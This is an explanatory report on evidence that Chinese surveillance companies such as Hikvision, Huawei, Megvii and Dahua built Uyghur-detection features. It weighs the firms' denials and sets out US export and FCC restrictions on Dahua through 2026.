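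A recording of a talk that Prosper gave to Hikvision's partners near Sydney in March 2023 revealed more of the findings. His team had received about 15,000 pages and read about 5,000 of them line by line. Some of the contracts had "concerning" language about groups of people, not just criminals, and Prosper said he had told Hikvision, "This is a problem." He also said his team had told the company that they would not "absolve" it, according to Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023). The team did not think Hikvision was responsible, but found that it had missed warning signs.

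The Moyu County contract worried Prosper most. It described the population as about 97 per cent Uyghur and noted a "strong religious atmosphere", according to The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official* (2023). The tender required face recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques and six panoramic cameras for a re-education camp.

Prosper called Hikvision's failure to notice the problem a "blind spot". He said Chinese companies had heard about terrorism but not about complaints from abroad. He also said Hikvision had built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government meant to use them. IPVM found in Hikvision's own financial disclosures that its contracts were to build the systems and then operate them, for 11 to 21 years in all. This counts against Prosper's account, because it is hard to run a network for that long without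 learning its purpose. The published conclusion could still be right about Hikvision's intentions when it signed, but the company had access to the wording about Uyghurs and mosques.

#### The Xinjiang Police Files

Hikvision had also dismissed reports that police used its cameras in the crackdown on Uyghurs as "unsubstantiated". IPVM's 2022 analysis of the leaked Xinjiang Police Files is strong evidence against that denial. In one 2018 case from Shufu County, described by Axios, a Hikvision camera filmed a Uyghur man's number plate. The police system matched the plate to his identity number and automatically alerted the nearest police station, flagging him for "immediate arrest" because he had links abroad. The number plate triggered the alert, rather than an ethnic label. Hikvision did not respond to Axios.

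### Huawei and Megvii

The Huawei document, dated 8 January 2018, reports on an interoperability test, which checked whether Huawei's servers, storage, cloud platform and cameras worked with software from Megvii, one of China's largest face recognition companies. It lists dozens of the software's "basic functions", including a "Uyghur alert", which passed. The document was marked confidential, but IPVM found it on Huawei's European website through a Google search. Huawei deleted it after IPVM asked for comment, and IPVM published it on 8 December 2020, alongside a report in the *Washington Post*.

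Huawei replied that this was "simply a test" with no real-world use, and that it supplied only general-purpose products. The report partly supports the second claim, since Megvii's software classified the faces. But companies usually run such tests so that customers can use the two products together. Huawei offered a Megvii face recognition package on its online marketplace, where it said the two companies had completed an interoperability test. IPVM could not establish whether this was the same test.

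After the report, the French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei, and Tommy Zwicky, a communications executive at Huawei Denmark, resigned because he could not explain the alarm. On 15 December Huawei issued a broader denial: "We do not develop or sell systems that identify people by their ethnic group". It said it was investigating.

Four weeks later IPVM published a patent application that Huawei had filed in July 2018 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the government's main research body. According to Healy, the application describes a system that identifies the race of passers-by as either Han or Uyghur. This counts against the denial of development, because someone at Huawei had worked out how such a system could run. It does not refute the claim that the function saw no real use, since companies patent many ideas they never build.

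Megvii told IPVM that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", and would not discuss the test report on the record. But its patent application from June 2019 describes sorting people into groups that include Han and Uyghur, and connecting to face recognition systems that police had already built. The *New York Times* had also named Megvii among the companies behind the technology. Megvii's denial is among the hardest to believe, because both the test and the patent application involve labelling ethnic groups.

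Other Chinese companies had similar features. A programmers' guide from Alibaba's cloud business included a check for whether a face was Uyghur, and camera maker Tiandy's development kit listed "the Uyghurs" beside yellow, black and white. IPVM reported Uyghur recognition at Uniview in November 2020. Alibaba was unusual in admitting it had developed the function, according to an IPVM report of December 2020.

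### What would refute the denials

The companies' best argument is that listing a feature in a specification doesn't prove that it worked or that anyone bought it. Marketing staff sometimes publish false claims, and the police ministry's draft standard and several tenders called for Uyghur detection, which gave manufacturers a reason to list it before building it or without ever building it.

A Hikvision brochure offered European customers profiling by "race/ethnicity" in collaboration with a British startup, FaiceTech, according to The Guardian's *Chinese security firm advertises ethnicity recognition technology while facing UK ban* (2022). FaiceTech denied ever having worked with Hikvision. Hikvision removed the brochure and said it had never sold the capability in Britain.

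Nor does a deletion prove much. A company would take down a false claim about Uyghurs as quickly as a true one.

Calling the references a mistake does not explain the test reports, since Dahua and Huawei must have had something to test. It is also less convincing because Dahua referred to Uyghurs or Xinjiang faces in its SDK, its police platform and its camera specifications, and a copying error in one would not explain the other two.

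| Denial | Main example | What would refute it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sold | Dahua | An invoice, a delivery record or a working copy from a police customer | Heart of City documents that list the warning as a feature |
| Only a test | Huawei | A log of alerts, or an account from an officer who received them | The Megvii package on Huawei's marketplace |
| Since removed | Hikvision | A newly supplied camera that still labels faces as Uyghur | The Chengmai contract |
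| An error in the text | Dahua's four cameras, Hikvision's 2019 page | A test showing that the listed cameras had the function | For Dahua, the SDK label and the 2019 internal test |

Outsiders would find it hard to disprove a claim that the feature was not sold, because the companies, their dealers and the police hold the invoices and delivery records. Anyone could disprove a claim that the feature was removed by buying a current camera and finding the feature still on it. But failing to find it would not confirm the claim, because a maker can load different firmware for police customers.

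## What US restrictions on Dahua cover, and what they leave out

The US government restricted Dahua twice before the reports of February 2021 and has added several measures since. It put Dahua on the Entity List, which limits what the company can buy from the United States, because of abuses in Xinjiang. All the other measures limit the purchase or sale of Dahua equipment in the United States for national security reasons. Most of these apply only to equipment used for public safety, the security of government buildings, surveillance of critical infrastructure, or "other national security purposes".

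| Measure | Who must comply | What it restricts | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, August 2018 | Federal agencies and recipients of federal funds | Buying Dahua equipment for security uses | National security |
| Entity List, October 2019 | Anyone supplying goods or technology under US export rules | Supplying Dahua without a licence | Human rights abuses in Xinjiang |
| Covered List, March 2021 | Recipients of federal telecoms subsidies | Spending them on Dahua equipment for security uses | National security |
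| Order on new models, November 2022 | Makers seeking approval for a device | Approval of any new Dahua model until regulators accept a sales plan | National security |
| Notice on older models, June 2026 | Importers and sellers | Importing or marketing approved Dahua models for security uses | National security |
| Component rule, October 2026 | Makers of any brand | Approval of new devices with certain Dahua-made parts, until regulators accept a sales plan | National security |

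### Exports to Dahua

The US Commerce Department added Dahua to its Entity List on 9 October 2019, sixteen months before the reports on the company's police software. US suppliers need a licence to export to the foreign bodies on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), names 28 bodies. Twenty are the Xinjiang police headquarters and institutions under it, and eight are companies, including Dahua, Hikvision and Megvii.

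The notice accuses the police of "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies of "enabling" them. It links all 28 to human rights abuses in China's campaign against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, including "high-technology surveillance". It does not explain what each company did or mention ethnic labels. Dahua protested its inclusion.

The licence requirement covers every item subject to US export rules, whether it comes from the United States, a third country or another firm in China. Officials consider licences case by case for a few categories, such as items that protect against chemical agents, and presume that they will refuse a licence for anything else, such as a processor. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the listing appears to be the first time the department used the list against companies over human rights abuses that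 did not otherwise involve items under US export rules.

An American can still buy a Dahua camera without breaking the export rule, so the trade publication CE Pro overstated the listing's scope when it wrote, in *U.S. Blacklists Hikvision, Dahua, Other Chinese Tech Co’s* (2019), that the listing effectively blocked the companies from doing business with US firms. The Los Angeles Times got the listing's scope right but wrote that Dahua was listed with 27 other companies, including Huawei. The 27 were mostly police bodies and did not include Huawei, which had been on the list since May 2019, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

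The listing has not kept all American technology out of such cameras. The China Project reported in 2023 that Hikvision, listed on the same day as Dahua, was selling cameras that had Uyghur detection and used chips from the US company Nvidia. Those chips may have come from old stock or a reseller, so the report does not prove that anyone violated the restrictions.

A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove them. In June 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the Commerce Department had loosened export controls and reportedly paused plans to add more Chinese firms to the list. The reported pause did not concern firms already listed.

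### Federal purchases

Congress had already restricted Dahua in section 889 of the defence act for 2019, which became law in August 2018. It bars federal agencies from buying or using video surveillance and telecoms equipment from Dahua, Hikvision and the radio maker Hytera, including their subsidiaries, for four security uses. From August 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times, it also barred the use of federal funds for new, extended or renewed contracts to buy Dahua equipment.

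In February 2021, these rules still allowed private US companies to buy Dahua cameras. Amazon had bought 1,500 thermal cameras from Dahua in a deal reportedly worth $10 million. US senators wrote to Amazon about the purchase, but the Entity List did not forbid it, because the list restricts supplying Dahua and Amazon was buying from it. Section 889 does not ban private purchases either, but it does restrict federal contracts with companies that themselves use the banned equipment, which gives large government contractors a reason for caution.

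The newspaper also counted 80 public contracts for Dahua equipment in California. Cities and school districts could lawfully buy the equipment with state or local money, but the largest contract involved federal money. In October 2020, Modesto City Schools paid $362,000 to buy and install 57 camera kits on school buses for contact tracing during the pandemic. A spokeswoman said the district had not known about the Entity List or the ban on using federal funds, and would buy no more Dahua equipment.

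The Modesto purchase looks like a breach of the ban. Because the ban depends on what the equipment is for, the district could have argued that contact tracing on a bus is not "public safety", but that argument seems weak, since the purpose was to protect children's health. The case also shows that a use-based ban can fail when the buyer doesn't know it exists.

### New models

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms and radio equipment, extended this limit from federal buyers to the wider market. In March 2020 Congress told it to publish a Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, including everything that section 889 defined as covered. The FCC published the list on 12 March 2021 and included Dahua's cameras for the four security uses. At first, this only stopped buyers from using FCC subsidies to buy the cameras for those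 uses.

The larger change came through the FCC's power to approve devices. Companies need FCC authorisation to import or market almost any product that emits radio energy. In June 2021 the FCC proposed to refuse authorisation to equipment on the Covered List. Some commenters doubted that it had the power to do so, but the Secure Equipment Act of November 2021 ordered the agency to adopt the ban.

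On paper, the resulting order of November 2022 still lets Dahua sell new cameras to a restaurant or a small shop, because those are not security uses. But the FCC will not authorise any new model until it has approved the company's plan for keeping its products away from prohibited buyers. By June 2026 it had approved no such plan, so new Dahua models had been shut out of the US market for every use for more than three years.

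Hikvision complained about the same barrier in a court filing, where it wrote that the FCC had finally conceded that there was a "freeze on Hikvision's applications" (Communications Daily, *Hikvision Asks DC Circuit to Order FCC Action on Device Certification Requests*, 2025).

### The court ruling of 2024

The US subsidiaries of Hikvision and Dahua challenged the 2022 order in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 2 April 2024 the court rejected their argument that the FCC should never have put their products on the Covered List, but agreed that the FCC had defined "critical infrastructure" too broadly.

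In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Pan (2024) wrote that Congress had ratified the contents of the list by passing the Secure Equipment Act, because it knew the companies' products were on it when it told the FCC to stop authorising listed equipment. The companies could therefore no longer argue that the FCC had misread an earlier law.

The court found the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure too broad. The definition included anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy, such as food, finance and health care, or to 55 functions the government considers critical, such as supplying water. The court found it implausible that every system connected to the food and agriculture sector was critical to national security. It told the FCC to write a narrower definition and justify it.

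The victory did little for the companies' sales, because the FCC would not approve any sales plan until it adopted a new definition. It did so only in July 2026, more than two years after the ruling.

### Older models

Cameras that the FCC had authorised before November 2022 remained legal to import and sell. In October 2025 the FCC voted 3–0 to adopt a procedure for stopping these imports and sales, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). The same order barred authorisation of products containing a radio transmitter module that is itself covered equipment. It also clarified that rebranding a product does not exempt it from the rules.

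Hikvision sued in December 2025, arguing that the FCC had exceeded its authority. The appeals court heard the case in October 2026, and the judges "did not seem persuaded" by Hikvision, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

On 26 June 2026 the FCC used the new procedure to ban the import and marketing of previously authorised equipment from the companies it had listed by 2024. The FCC's notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), covers Huawei's and ZTE's equipment for all uses, but Dahua's only for security uses. A dealer may therefore still import an old Dahua model for a private home, but not for a police station. Deng (2026), in the *South China Morning Post* report *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*, described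 the ban as covering older models from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, without this distinction.

The FCC also suspended the part about critical infrastructure until it had defined the term. The notice does not affect cameras that people already own, so under this rule Modesto's school buses, for example, could keep theirs.

Hikvision told Deng that the ban was "not based on technical evidence or findings". The claim has some merit, since the FCC relied chiefly on Congress's 2018 decision and did not report testing the cameras. But the law requires the FCC to accept such decisions, so the lack of testing does not make the ban unlawful.

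The FCC's July 2026 order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, supplied the missing definition of critical infrastructure. The term now means systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The FCC dropped the words "connected to" but kept the 16 sectors and 55 functions as guidance. Hikvision objected that this made little or no practical difference and proposed a closed list of ten kinds of systems and assets. The FCC replied that a system must now be vital, not merely part of an important sector. A dealer may still struggle to tell whether a particular food warehouse qualifies.

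### Parts inside other brands

The July order also closed a gap that had mattered more for Dahua since it stopped selling in the US under its own name. Another manufacturer had been able to put a Dahua-made circuit board in its camera and get the camera authorised. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to authorise any new device with a "logic-bearing" part, such as a chip or circuit board, if it would refuse the same device from the part's maker.

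A video surveillance camera with a Dahua-made chip is restricted in the same way as Dahua's own new models. The FCC cannot authorise it until it approves a sales plan from Dahua, and after that could authorise it only for uses the ban does not cover. The law firm Wiley notes in its *Covered List Roundup* of October 2026 that no central list exists of the companies whose parts trigger this restriction. Manufacturers must work out for themselves whether a supplier belongs to a listed company.

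The FCC first applied the rule on 22 October, when it banned a video transmitter and a dashboard camera. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). HiSilicon advertised the chips as having built-in human face detection. The FCC mentioned this, but it banned the devices because of who made the chips, and the ban would have applied even if the chips could not detect faces.

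The rule is also limited to hardware. The FCC has asked for comments on extending it to software but has not yet done so. Uyghur detection and the race filter in SmartPSS are both software. Customers install SmartPSS on ordinary computers, and the program emits no radio energy of its own, so the FCC's authorisation system is poorly suited to controlling it.

### How companies responded

Dahua also lost business partners. The German manufacturer Bosch reviewed its relationship with the company, and the Security Industry Association, the main US trade body, expelled it. Retailers dropped Lorex, a home camera brand that Dahua owned and later sold. Texas sued Lorex in February 2026, after the sale.

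Dahua sold its North American business in 2024 and then dissolved its US subsidiary, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *FCC Targets ‘Covered List’ Firms in Telecom Authorization Overhaul*. The freeze on new models gave it a strong commercial reason to leave, since a camera maker that can sell only old models falls behind its competitors. Dahua's products remained in the country after it left. SecurityInfoWatch also reports that the FCC reviewed the authorisations of another camera company, Luminys, because of its past association with Dahua-branded products, and has closed the review.

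Britain, Australia and the Canadian province of Quebec have also limited the use of Dahua equipment by public bodies.

### Whether the 2021 reports led to the restrictions

Section 889 and Dahua's Entity List entry came before the reports, so the reports cannot have caused them. Dahua would also have been on the FCC's Covered List even if nobody had found the police documents. The FCC published the list a month after the reports, but Congress had ordered it a year earlier, and rules the FCC adopted in December 2020 required the agency to accept section 889 as a source.

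It is more plausible that the reports of Uyghur alerts influenced the Secure Equipment Act of November 2021, since members of Congress may have had them in mind when they voted. However, the appeals court explained the act as a response to doubts about the FCC's powers, and the later orders rely on national security. Removing every ethnic label from its products would not by itself take Dahua off the Covered List.

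The evidence that the reporting influenced individual customers is better, though it did not influence Daniel Lewkovitz, who had found the race filter himself. Modesto's decision to stop buying is the clearest case, but the district said its problem was the federal rules, not the treatment of Uyghurs. Bosch, the trade association and the retailers may have acted because of the human rights findings, but the tightening US rules are also a plausible motive.

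### Sales to police in China

No US measure directly bans Dahua from developing Uyghur detection or selling it to Chinese police. Section 889 and the FCC rules concern equipment in the United States. Police in Hangzhou or Shanghai don't need American approval to buy a Chinese camera with Chinese software.

The Entity List can make Dahua's products more expensive or less capable by cutting off its supply of American chips and other parts. Dahua can get around this if it finds Chinese substitutes or suppliers willing to break the rule.

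The list also restricts supplies to the Xinjiang police. The 2019 notice names the police bureaus of Kashgar prefecture, which includes Yarkant county, and Bayingolin prefecture, which includes Qiemo county. Dahua had won large surveillance contracts in both counties. Because the rule covers transfers within China, a supplier would need a US licence to give those bureaus any product that falls under US export rules. Some foreign-made products fall under those rules because they contain enough controlled American technology, so the licence requirement could in principle apply to a Dahua server or camera.

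The restriction depends on where the parts come from, so a Dahua system without enough American content falls outside it, even if it labels every passer-by as Uyghur or non-Uyghur. The only police listed in the 2019 notice are in Xinjiang, whereas most of the known tenders for Uyghur detection came from other parts of China.
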